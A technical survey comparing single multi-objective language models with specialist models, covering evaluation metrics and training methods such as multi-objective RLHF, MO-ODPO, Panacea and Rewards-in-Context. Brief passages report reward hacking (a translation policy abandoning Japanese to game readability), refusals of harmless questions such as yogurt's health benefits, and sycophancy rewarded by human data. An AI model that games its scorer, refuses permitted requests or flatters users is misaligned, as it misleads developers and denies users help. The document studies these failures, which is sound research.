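# One language model aligned to many objectives, compared with specialist models

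## What is compared and how the difference is measured

Developers want a language model to do many things well, such as answering helpfully, refusing dangerous requests, writing code that runs, solving mathematics problems and operating other software. Each of these is an objective, meaning anything a developer trains a model to score well on. A developer with several objectives can train one model on all of them, or train a separate model for each and then either keep the whole set or combine them into one model. A single model is simpler to store and run, and nobody has to decide which model should receive each request. The advantage of separate models is that each gets a training run devoted to its own objective. Researchers compare the two approaches to find out whether the single model performs worse, and their answers depend a good deal on what they measure and what they hold fixed.

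### Policies, rewards, specialists and generalists

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Together, these draws define a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which is called the model's policy. A scorer gives each answer a number, called the reward, on one objective. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that answers with a high reward become more probable.

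A reward model learns from human or AI judgements to score answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy against that score. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as whether a unit test passes or a final answer matches the known one. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used short Python functions to check whether an answer obeys an instruction such as mentioning a certain word at least three times. They found that policies trained on such checks tend to put the checkable constraint ahead of the request it came with, and they suggest adding a reward model's score to counter this. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a comparison of ways to train on five domains, therefore overstates the benefit of verifiable rewards when it credits them with eliminating reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score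 without doing what the developer wanted.

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then maximises

reward − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. The penalty limits how far training can push the policy towards strange answers that the scorer happens to overrate.

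A specialist is a model trained on one objective, one domain or one fixed combination of properties. In chemistry, for example, Dey, Hu and Ning (2025), in *GeLLM³O*, trained language models to modify drug-like molecules, and one of their specialists had to improve three properties together: passage into the brain, binding to a dopamine receptor, and solubility in fat. A specialist can therefore have several objectives, as long as the set is fixed. A generalist is one model meant to serve all the objectives, whether the developer used mixed training from the outset or merged or distilled finished specialists.

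### Objectives on the same answer, objectives on different prompts

The literature often runs together two situations that need different expectations.

Sometimes several scorers judge the same answer, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the standard pair. The developer chooses preference weights, which sum to one and set how much each objective counts, and usually trains on the weighted sum of the rewards, a step known as scalarisation. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, turkeys and larger game. With equal weights, it gave a list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. No answer can be both a full list and a refusal, so a larger model would face the same trade-off. Training two specialists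 does not remove it either, since each gives one of the two extreme answers.

Lee and colleagues measured how strongly different objectives conflict. They took pairs of answers from a model trained for neither objective and counted how often two reward models ranked the pair the same way, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The harmlessness and helpfulness reward models agreed on 26% of pairs, so the answer that one scored higher usually scored lower on the other. Humour and helpfulness agreed on 36% to 38%, depending on the dataset. Summary quality and faithfulness to the source agreed on 44%, close enough to independence that there was little trade-off between them.

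These percentages describe particular reward models, though, and only indirectly the human values behind them. Some of the measured conflict between two objectives comes from defects in a scorer. In the same experiments, policies with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave that refusal a high score, but a different harmlessness scorer penalised it.

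In the other situation, each prompt has its own scorer. A mathematics problem goes to an answer checker, and a request that needs software tools goes to a test of whether the tools did the job. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) defines the training objective as a sum over domains, where each domain's verifier scores the answers to its prompts and each domain is weighted by its share of the training prompts. Nothing in these objectives forces a compromise. If a policy could take any form, the best one for the sum would give the best mathematics answers on mathematics prompts and the best tool calls on tool prompts, so it would match every specialist. Any gap must therefore come from practical obstacles that a developer can hope to reduce, such as too few parameters, updates that undo one another, a small share of the data, or a run that stopped early.

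Robotics researchers make the same distinction between what they call multi-objective and multi-task learning. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) adds that in both, parameter changes that help one objective can hurt another. Because they share this difficulty, a training curve alone will not show which of the two is being used.

Real domains can also contain both situations at once. For example, a user may ask for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A developer may file this request under "instruction following", a domain with its own verifiable reward, but the answer should also be a usable recipe, which the checking function doesn't test. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such constraints and raised its score on IFEval, the usual test of them, from 81.1 to 92.2. Its score on AlpacaEval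 2, a test of general chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

### Gap, recovery rate and transfer

The gap is the specialist's score on its target minus the generalist's score on the same target. The recovery rate is the generalist's average gain over the starting model as a share of the specialists' average gain.

In an invented example, a starting model scores 60 on a coding test, a specialist trained from it scores 80, and a generalist trained from it scores 75. The gap is 80 − 75 = 5 points. The specialist gained 20 points and the generalist gained 15, so the recovery rate is 15 ÷ 20 = 75%.

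One could also divide 75 by 80 and report that the generalist has 94% of the specialist's score. That figure is flattering because it includes the 75% that the starting model had before any training. In *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the six specialists averaged 73.67 and the starting model already averaged 70.10, so the starting model would have scored 95% on the simple ratio. The paper's main measure is the recovery rate, on which the starting model scores zero.

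They average the gains over all six capabilities before dividing, which is sound because a small specialist gain can distort the recovery rate for a single capability. Their specialist in multi-step business tasks improved on the starting model by only 1.66 points. A generalist made by a plain form of multi-teacher on-policy distillation (training one model on its own answers, with the specialists as teachers) fell 3.64 points below the starting model on those tasks. The recovery rate for that capability alone would be minus 219%, mostly because the denominator is so small.

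The gap is defined on each specialist's "own target" because an overall average can hide losses there. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combined a mathematics specialist and a coding specialist into a generalist that kept most of what each had gained and was more accurate on average than either. The generalist could do somewhat worse than each specialist in that specialist's own domain and still have the higher average, because each specialist is far behind in the other's domain. Breadth is reasonable to want, but an average that rewards it doesn't measure the gap.

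A specialist can be a weak baseline even in the domain it was trained on. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the model trained on science scored 53.79 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the generalist trained on all five domains scored almost the same, 53.62. But the model trained only on mathematics scored 58.46, so the generalist was nearly five points behind the best available specialist. The gap can also be negative, as on that study's tool-use test, where the generalist scored 60.74 and the tool-use specialist scored 59.14.

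Transfer is the change in one objective's score caused by training on another, positive if the score rises and negative if it falls. It can be large, and the effect of one objective on another can differ from the reverse effect. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, found that training a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction following alone lowered its tool-use score by 9.8 points. Such one-to-one effects may not predict the gap between a model trained on all the objectives and a specialist. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on any one of the other four domains barely changed the tool-use score, but the model trained on all five together beat the tool-use specialist. Training on mathematics may improve tool use only when the model is also trained on tool use.

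### Fronts and hypervolume

When several objectives apply to the same answer, a single score per model omits most of the relevant information, since one model may offer many trade-offs. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. In practice, researchers approximate it. For two objectives, Lee and colleagues varied the weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1 and plotted the eleven results. Their reference method trained a separate model for each setting, while their own generalist model took the weights from the prompt.

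Hypervolume summarizes a front as one number. With two objectives, each point on the front is one corner of a rectangle, and the opposite corner is a fixed reference point chosen to be worse than everything of interest. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. A front that reaches further out or spreads more widely has a larger hypervolume.

*APEX* (2026), a study of image generation with several rewards, notes that the choice of reference point affects how a hypervolume should be read. Lee and colleagues set theirs just below the worst result of any method they tested, so adding one more bad method could change every score. Units matter too, because stretching the scale of one objective stretches the area. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026), on writing code for chip designs, describes a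 correction, which is to rescale each objective by its lowest and highest value on the best possible front, then divide the generalist's hypervolume by that front's hypervolume. If the best possible front is unknown, the pooled undominated results of the specialists can be used instead. The ratio is the closest equivalent to a recovery rate for fronts, although it includes what the starting model could already do.

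A model with a good front can still serve individual users badly. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preference weights as an input, points out that a policy can have a high hypervolume even if it lands near the ideal front only some of the time, so hypervolume doesn't show how reliable a single answer is. Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users get the trade-off they asked for, so Lee and colleagues also report the average weighted reward at the requested weights. On their summarisation task, a method called Panacea had the lowest hypervolume of the five methods they tabulated but the highest average weighted reward.

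### Kinds of held-out target

Everything so far concerns targets the generalist trained on. A held-out target is one the developer uses only for testing. Five kinds appear in the literature, and they differ in what changes between training and testing.

| Held-out target | New at the test | Already covered in training |
|---|---|---|
| Combination | A set of properties to satisfy together | Each property, in other sets |
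| Objective | A quality or constraint to satisfy | Other qualities or constraints |
| Scorer | The reward model or judge | The same objective under another scorer |
| Wording | The phrasing of the request | The same request in other words |
| Task | The sort of work | Other sorts of work |

Success on one kind of test is weak evidence of success on the others, because each requires the model to have learned something different in training. To handle a new combination, a model must put familiar skills together. To do well under a new scorer, it must have learned the objective rather than the old scorer's quirks. To handle a new wording, it must have tied its skill to the meaning of the request rather than to particular phrases.

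The generalist molecule models handled new combinations of properties well but were sensitive to changes in wording. The two main generalists of Dey and colleagues succeeded on 88.7% and 90.8% of molecules, on average, for combinations of properties absent from their training. When the researchers kept the combinations from training but changed the instruction and the names of the properties, the generalists' success rate dropped by about 7% on average, while the specialists' stayed steady. The researchers suggest that the generalists had trained on the same property names more often and become too dependent on them.

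*Large Language Models for Controllable Multi-property Multi-objective Molecule Optimization* (2025), a study of related models, reports the reverse. With new wording, the specialists lost more than 5% on two of five combinations, while the generalists held steady. The study attributes this to the generalists' wider range of tasks and instructions. Both explanations are plausible but predict opposite results, so it seems unwise to assume either for a new model.

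A method's good results may not hold up when different reward models score the same answers. Lee and colleagues took answers that each method had already produced and rescored them with reward models that had not been used in training. Their own method stayed ahead, but performance dropped sharply for a method based on reward-conditioned training, in which the developer writes target scores into the prompt. This suggests that the second method had fitted the original reward models more than the qualities those models were meant to measure.

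The evidence on new objectives is mixed in these studies. The constraint-trained model that scored 92.2 on IFEval scored 44.6 on IFBench, a test that Pyatkin and colleagues built from 58 constraints absent from training, each with its own checking function. It had scored 25.5 before training, so some of the improvement carried over, but far less than the IFEval score would suggest. Lee and colleagues got better results in an easier case, where only half of the target was new. They trained a policy on harmlessness and helpfulness, then changed the prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness. The policy covered four to five times the range achieved by prompting the starting model.

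Tests on new tasks often check whether a model has got worse rather than whether it has improved. Wu and colleagues tested factual recall and reasoning over long documents, neither of which was in the training data, and found that none of their generalists scored below the starting model. This suggests that the generalists did not forget these skills, but it is not evidence that they became better at unfamiliar work.

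The model's 88.7% on new combinations is higher than its 76.1% average on combinations it had trained on, most likely because the new combinations were easier. Its score on trained combinations is therefore a poor baseline for the new ones. Measuring the gap between the model and a specialist on a held-out target requires training a specialist on that target, which few studies do.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

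The specialists and the generalist should be trained from the same starting model, and researchers should preferably repeat the comparison with several starting models. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) compared specialists with one jointly trained model on customer-support work for thirteen starting models. In twelve, the specialists and the generalist scored within 2.5 points of each other. In the thirteenth, Qwen3-1.7B, the specialists averaged 64.5 and the generalist 58.0, so testing only that model would have given a very different result.

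A comparison on equal data can give the generalist either the same examples for each objective that the specialist had, or the same number of examples in total. Dey and colleagues gave it the same examples for each objective. On their hardest trained combination, with four properties and 624 training pairs, the best specialist succeeded on 30.0% of molecules and the best generalist on 57.4%. The generalist had also learned from the training pairs of many neighbouring combinations. This is a real advantage of training one model, but the result shows how much related data can help when a target has few examples of its own. A specialist with thousands of pairs for that combination might have matched the generalist.

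The result of the comparison changes most easily with how compute is counted. In *To Mix or To Merge*, one mixed run reached about the same scores as five specialists distilled into one model, with 58.3% of the GPU hours. When the researchers cut each specialist's training from 400 steps to 200, so that the five runs together matched the mixed run's 1,000 steps, the mixed run scored 4.15 points higher on average. The result also depends on whether the specialists' training is counted. Wu and colleagues found that distillation took less than a fifth of the compute used to train the five specialists, but when that training was included, distillation was the most compute-intensive way to produce a single model.

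Neglecting tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate, for one side of a comparison can produce a difference even when neither method is better. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) revisited four published comparisons in which distillation on the student's own answers had beaten ordinary training on the teachers' answers. The reported advantages shrank substantially once they filtered the teachers' answers for quality and tuned the simpler method separately. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) had already found that a plain weighted sum with well-chosen weights could match the special methods designed to beat it.

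Identical settings don't guarantee equal treatment either. If a generalist learns from two equally weighted rewards, each reward counts half as much as it would for a specialist, while the drift penalty still counts in full. Lee and colleagues show that a policy that ignored the weights would need half of a specialist's penalty coefficient, β, to keep the same balance between reward and penalty.

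Each model must also be allowed the same number of attempts. Wu and colleagues tested on competition mathematics and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. With one attempt, their trained models beat the starting model by 4.5 to 6.9 points. With 32 attempts, the generalists were no longer distinguishable from the starting model. Dey and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing 20 candidates per molecule from every model.

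A comparison can meet all these conditions and still mislead if it reports only an average. Wu and colleagues tested three ways of making a generalist whose average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but two of them were 8.6 points apart on one set of mathematics problems. The distilled generalist of Liang and colleagues that became worse at business tasks still had an average recovery rate of 30%.

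Lee and colleagues prove a small result about how this happens when a developer trains for the average. Suppose a change to the policy gains some amount for 90% of the preference weights and loses the same amount for the other 10%, which the policy already served worst. The average rises by 0.8 of that amount, so training favours the change even though it leaves the worst-off users worse off. Reporting the lowest score next to the average reveals this loss. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of training on a fixed budget, also reports the share of its eleven tests on which one method matches or beats another. A loss of half a point and a loss of twelve points affect that share equally, so a reader who cares about one objective still needs the separate scores.

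## Training one model on several objectives at once

Methods for training a generalist on several objectives differ mainly in when the preference weights are applied. The developer can fix them before training, let the user supply them with each request, or use them only to choose among finished answers. This choice largely determines how many models the developer has to train and how much computation each request takes. The methods are mostly meant for objectives that apply to the same answer. When each prompt has its own scorer, the developer can simply train on a mixture of prompts.

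### Multi-objective RLHF

Multi-objective RLHF combines several rewards into a single number, a step called scalarisation. The developer starts with one scorer per objective. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate reward model for each of about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and conciseness. The reward models learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements of which of two answers was better on each principle. Williams expected a narrow principle to be easier to learn than overall quality.

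Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. Every scorer gives every answer a reward.
3. The training code rescales the rewards to a common scale, multiplies each by its preference weight and adds them up.
4. An update makes answers with a high total more probable and answers with a low total less probable.

The drift penalty from ordinary RLHF stays in place. In the form given by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, the weighted sum takes the place of the single reward:

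w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where the *r*s are the rewards and the *w*s are the preference weights. Nothing else changes, so developers can reuse their existing training code.

The rescaling in step 3 is easy to skip, but without it the weights may not give each objective its intended influence. Suppose a helpfulness model gives scores between −10 and 10, while a citation checker gives scores between 0 and 1. Answer A scores 6 on helpfulness and 0.1 on citations, and answer B scores 4 and 0.9. With equal weights and no rescaling, A totals 3.05 and B totals 2.45, so training favours A, although it is only a little more helpful and its citations are nearly worthless. If the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores, is 4 for helpfulness and 0.3 for citations, dividing each reward by its standard deviation puts A ahead by 0.5 on helpfulness and B ahead by about 2.7 on citations, so training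 favours B.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular update rule, makes this problem easy to miss because it already includes a normalisation step. It draws a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the answer's advantage, sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. But if the developer adds up the rewards first, GRPO normalises only the total.

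In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each reward counts when a developer adds several rewards together. For large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no influence. If the developer normalises the rewards before adding them, both correlations are 0.71.

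The same researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. When trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words. It eventually stopped using Japanese characters, and one output in English scored 0.99 for readability.

Adding rewards before normalising them also loses information when their scales already match. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first answer passes neither test, GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one test or both. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second passes both, so training reinforces the better answer more strongly. The paper's method then normalises the summed advantages across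 the batch, so that updates don't grow as the developer adds rewards.

Liu and colleagues overstate what separate normalisation recovers in one example. Two of the three answers pass only the first test, and the third passes only the second. They write that it gives non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so all three advantages are still zero. This seems reasonable, since each answer passed one test.

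When rewards are normalised within a group, the standard deviation is zero if every answer gets the same reward. *Decomposer* (2026), a study of turning symbolic music into programs, therefore adds a small constant to the divisor. But a tiny difference in reward can still count as much as a large one. In a group of two, rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 produce practically the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, and with a noisy reward model, much of the smaller difference may be noise. Using the standard deviation of a whole dataset avoids this problem, but that value can go out of date as the policy changes.

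Even when rewards are well scaled, their weights may not produce the intended trade-off. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. They suggest giving the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. For example, a policy could receive the reward for a short solution only if the solution is correct.

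The developer must also decide how to set the weights. Williams fitted them to a dataset of human preferences with logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a choice between two options. Sycophancy was the only principle to receive a negative weight, because the answers people preferred were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. This flaw in the data would have been hard to see with a single reward model. A developer who uses separate reward models can correct for it by setting the weight by hand, without collecting new judgements.

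A weighted sum also lets a very high score on one objective make up for a failure on another. Williams tried six alternatives, including the lowest reward, the median and the geometric mean, and could not distinguish their results from noise. The choice can still matter in principle. Using the lowest reward prevents this compensation but can make a policy overly cautious. The geometric mean multiplies the rewards together and requires them all to be positive, so it does not work on rewards normalised to an average of zero.

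### Why fixed weights need a run for each trade-off

Each update uses only the weighted total, and the policy never receives the weights, so it learns a single compromise, the best it can find for that total. A user who wants a different compromise needs a policy from a different training run.

The number of runs rises quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives have 11 possible settings, three have 66, four have 286 and five have 1,001. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used 1,477 GPU hours for multi-objective RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter model at five settings of two weights, about 295 per setting. At that rate, covering all 66 settings for three objectives would take more than 19,000 GPU hours.

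This drawback doesn't matter much to a developer who plans to give every user the same assistant, because a few trial runs may be enough to find acceptable weights. It matters more when users want different trade-offs, or when the developer wants to adjust the balance after seeing the model in use.

### Policies that take the weights as an input

A preference-conditioned policy avoids repeated training runs by taking the objective weights as input along with the prompt. The developer varies the weights during training and rewards the policy for following the ones it was given.

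Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, built such a method, called MO-ODPO, on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. MO-ODPO creates its pairs as it goes:

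1. It draws random weights, rounded to one decimal place, and writes them in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
2. The policy writes two answers to this extended prompt.
3. The reward models score both answers using only the original prompt, so the requested weights can't influence the scores.
4. The answer with the higher weighted sum becomes the preferred one, and DPO updates the policy.

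Suppose one answer to a user's question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and a second scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the totals are 0.78 and 0.48, so the first answer scores higher. With the weights reversed, the totals are 0.42 and 0.72, so the second scores higher. Since the question is the same in both cases, the policy has to learn to use the weights given before it to produce the higher-scoring answer.

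How often this happens depends on which weights the developer draws. MO-ODPO uses a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random numbers that sum to one. When its parameter α is 1, all combinations of weights are equally likely. Lowering α below 1 makes draws that put nearly all the weight on one objective more common, and raising it above 1 makes draws close to equal weights more common.

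Setting α too low or too high can harm the policy. On a dialogue task with helpfulness and harmlessness as objectives, Gupta and colleagues found that a low α produced a policy that was either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. A low α gives mostly extreme weights, so the policy is rarely trained on compromises. On a summarisation task, a high α produced a policy that made much the same trade-off whatever the weights were. A high α gives mostly near-equal weights, which seldom change which answer is preferred, so the policy can ignore them with little penalty. The best values were 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summarisation, which suggests that developers must tune α again for each set of objectives.

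Multi-Objective Control (MOC) also writes the weights into the prompt, but adds an explicit penalty for not following them. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained it on eleven settings of two weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The training objective is the usual weighted reward, minus a penalty if the squared difference between the policy's average rewards and the weights themselves exceeds a threshold.

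The second part of the objective can penalize the policy even when its average rewards exceed the user's weights. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.9, the policy incurs a penalty if the threshold is low enough. On its own, this penalty would push both rewards down, while the first part of the objective pushes them up. He and colleagues accept this because they want the policy to follow the user's weights, and they stress that a higher reward is not always better for that purpose. However, the rewards must therefore be on a scale where comparing them with weights between 0 and 1 makes sense.

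MOC also recalculates the balance between the two parts at every step. The exact version would compute a separate parameter change to improve each part, then find the mixture of the two changes with the smallest size. A known result guarantees that following this mixture improves both parts, unless the mixture is zero and the policy has reached a point where no such improvement exists. Computing the changes separately takes too much computation for a large model, so MOC instead minimises an upper bound that needs no extra passes of gradient computation. The guarantee for the exact version does not automatically extend to this bound, but using it made it possible to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 GPU.

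Panacea puts the weights inside the model instead of the prompt. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, started from low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each of the model's large matrices of parameters unchanged and trains a small correction, called an adapter, to add to it. Panacea writes the correction as a product of three matrices:

new matrix = original matrix + U Σ Vᵀ

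The columns of U and V define a few directions in which the layer can change. Σ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, the singular values, set how far the layer moves in each direction. Panacea learns most of these entries in the usual way. It sets one entry per objective to that objective's preference weight, multiplied by a scaling factor learned separately for each matrix. The scaling is necessary because the learned entries were typically between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than the weights.

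At each training step, the method draws random weights, inserts them into every adapted layer, and updates the policy on the rewards combined with those weights. A user can later insert new weights without further training. Setting the weight on humour to zero removes the direction reserved for humour but keeps the other directions, including those shared by all objectives. Zhong and colleagues applied the method to problems with up to ten objectives, where a separate training run for every setting of the weights would be impractical.

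Writing weights in the prompt is simpler to operate because the server can treat them as ordinary text. With Panacea, the server has to apply different singular values for different users. This should add little overhead if the server keeps the adapter separate from the original matrices, which requires software that supports it. Neither approach guarantees the requested balance, because a policy may respond too weakly to the weights, or respond well to some settings and badly to others.

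### Reward-conditioned training

Reward-conditioned training lets the user request scores instead of weights. The developer scores existing answers, adds the scores to their prompts, and fine-tunes the model to produce each answer from its prompt and scores. The model learns what answers with different scores look like, so a user who requests high scores should get an answer that would earn them.

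SteerLM, an early method of this kind, uses human-readable attributes. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists humour and toxicity among them, so a user could request a high score for humour and a low score for toxicity. Each attribute has a small number of possible values, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10. According to Yang and colleagues, this limits how well SteerLM can extrapolate to scores higher than those in the data. They also point out that SteerLM was not designed to find good trade-offs between attributes.

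The Rewards-in-Context method has three stages. In the first, several reward models score every answer in a dataset. The method normalises each reward model's scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, rounds them to one decimal place, and adds them to the prompt, each after a label. It then fine-tunes the language model on all the answers, including bad ones. In ordinary fine-tuning, the bad answers would teach the model to write badly, but here their low scores help it learn to distinguish them from good answers.

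Few answers in the dataset score highly on several rewards at once, so in the second stage the fine-tuned model generates new answers, with the requested score set to the maximum for every reward except one, which gets a random value. The reward models score them, and the method fine-tunes the model again on a filtered selection of the new and original answers.

The third stage converts a user's preference weights into scores to request. Yang and colleagues request the maximum score for every objective whose weight is at least its equal share, which is 0.5 when there are two objectives. If scores run from −4 to 4, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 become scores of 4 and 4, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become 4 and −0.8. A linear mapping from the lowest score at weight 0 to the highest at weight 1 would give lower scores in both cases. The equal weights would become 0 and 0, which is only average, and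 the unequal weights would become 2.4 and −2.4.

All of this requires knowing each reward's range, which a method based on preference weights does not need in the same way. Weights always lie between 0 and 1, but a score of 8 could be excellent from one reward model and mediocre from another. To set the range, Yang and colleagues drew 50,000 random numbers from a normal distribution and used the largest and smallest, which are usually about 4 and −4. Using the highest and lowest scores in their dataset would have let a single outlier set the limit.

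Those limits are ambitious. In a standard normal distribution, about one value in 32,000 exceeds 4. The dialogue dataset had about 160,000 examples. If its scores followed that distribution, about five answers would exceed 4 on any one reward, and very likely none would exceed 4 on two independent rewards. A model asked for 4 on both would therefore probably have to extrapolate beyond its training data, and on prompts where the objectives conflict, such an answer may not exist.

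Zhang and colleagues use a judge that gives each answer a single quality score with a fixed maximum, such as 10, so that the highest request is unambiguous. They also replace supervised fine-tuning with DPO. Each pair of answers produces two training examples. If the answers score 9 and 8, the first is preferred when the prompt requests a 9, and the second when it requests an 8. Ordinary DPO would make the answer that scored 8 less probable, even though it was nearly as good. At test time the prompt always requests a 10.

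Rewards-in-Context takes less compute to train than multi-objective RLHF, though the headline comparison exaggerates the difference. With two rounds of the second stage, it took 153 GPU hours, about a tenth of the 1,477 hours for multi-objective RLHF. But the 1,477 hours cover five policies, so the tenfold saving applies only to a developer who would otherwise train all five. Compared with training one of those policies, Rewards-in-Context took about half as long with the second stage and about a fifth as long, 54 hours, without it.

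### Rejection sampling with several rewards

Rejection sampling selects among a policy's answers without changing the policy. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the scorers rate them, and a rule determines which to keep. The developer can give the selected answers to users or collect them as training data.

When a developer combines several rewards while answering users, the usual method is best-of-*n*, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline. The policy draws *n* answers and returns the one with the highest weighted sum of rewards. The user can change the weights with every request, and the developer trains only the reward models. However, each request requires generating *n* answers and scoring each one with every reward model.

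The other common rule sets a threshold for every reward and keeps only the answers that pass them all. This suits properties that users regard as requirements, but the policy must generate more answers to find one that passes as requirements are added. Suppose each of four independent properties holds in half the samples. The share with all four is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, so the policy must generate 16 answers on average to get one that passes.

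If an answer must have four independent properties, and each holds in half of the policy's samples, one sample in 16 passes on average. The chance that 16 samples all fail is (15/16)¹⁶, or about 36%, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires 47 samples. With ten such properties, only one sample in 1,024 would pass. Better training sharply reduces the number of samples needed. If each of the four properties holds in 80% of samples, 41% pass, and the policy needs about two and a half samples per success on average.

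The 1 in 16 figure also assumes that the properties are independent. Success is more frequent if they tend to occur together and rarer if they conflict. If no answer has both of two required properties, more sampling will not help.

Ranking by the sum of rewards always returns an answer, but that answer may fail a requirement. For example, an answer that scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 on four rewards has a higher sum (3.1) than one that scores 0.75 on each (3.0), but only the second passes a threshold of 0.5 on every reward. A developer can combine the two rules by discarding answers that fail a threshold and ranking the rest by sum.

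To use the selected answers as training data, the developer fine-tunes the policy on them, so that it is more likely to produce a good answer on the first try. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this with three rewards in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*. The first measured whether the answer contained the key facts, the second whether the cited passages supported each sentence, and the third whether each citation was relevant. In the simpler of their two versions, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the answer with the highest total reward became a training example.

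Their other version made a selection after each sentence. The model kept eight partial answers, wrote two possible next sentences for each, and retained the best eight of the resulting 16. This removes a bad sentence before the model builds on it, and it gave better results than selecting only among whole answers.

Rewards can end up on different scales without anyone choosing this. In this study, each key fact, supported sentence and relevant citation earned 0.2 points. A question with three key facts therefore offers at most 0.6 points for correctness, while an answer with six supported sentences, each with a relevant citation, earns 2.4 points for its citations. Longer answers can tilt the total towards citations even though the weights are nominally equal.

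Rejection sampling can select only from what the policy already writes. Before training, the Llama model that Huang and colleagues used cited sources in very few of its sentences, so they fine-tuned it on answers from ChatGPT before they began sampling. A developer whose policy almost never satisfies one of the objectives would need a similar first step.

How strictly to filter training data depends on whether the prompts include the reward scores. Rewards-in-Context discards an answer only if it falls below the threshold on every reward. If there are two independent rewards and 30% of answers exceed the threshold on each, this rule keeps 51% of the answers, whereas requiring success on both would keep 9%. The lenient rule retains answers that score high on one reward and low on the other. These answers are useful when the scores are in the prompt, because users may request that combination.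 In plain fine-tuning, where the prompt contains no scores, they would train the model to produce answers that do poorly on either reward.

A model trained on selected answers has a fixed trade-off between objectives, like a policy from multi-objective RLHF, but changing the objectives' weights takes less computation. If the developer has stored every sample with its separate scores, they can rank the samples again with the new weights and repeat the fine-tuning without generating new ones.

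### DPO for several objectives

MO-ODPO and the method of Zhang and colleagues use the standard DPO loss and change the data. Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), developed by Zhou and colleagues, changes the loss instead, and needs preference pairs for one objective and reward models for the others.

Standard DPO rests on an equivalence between rewards and policies. The best policy for a given reward and drift penalty assigns each answer a probability that reveals its reward:

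reward = β × log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can fit the policy directly to people's choices without training a reward model first.

In MODPO, the policy should correspond to the weighted sum of all the rewards, but the preference pairs reflect only one of them, such as helpfulness. The method recovers helpfulness by subtraction: take the weighted sum, remove the weighted contribution of the other rewards, and divide by the weight on helpfulness. For two objectives, the loss for a pair is

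−log σ( (β ÷ w₁) × (L₊ − L₋) − (w₂ ÷ w₁) × (r₊ − r₋) )

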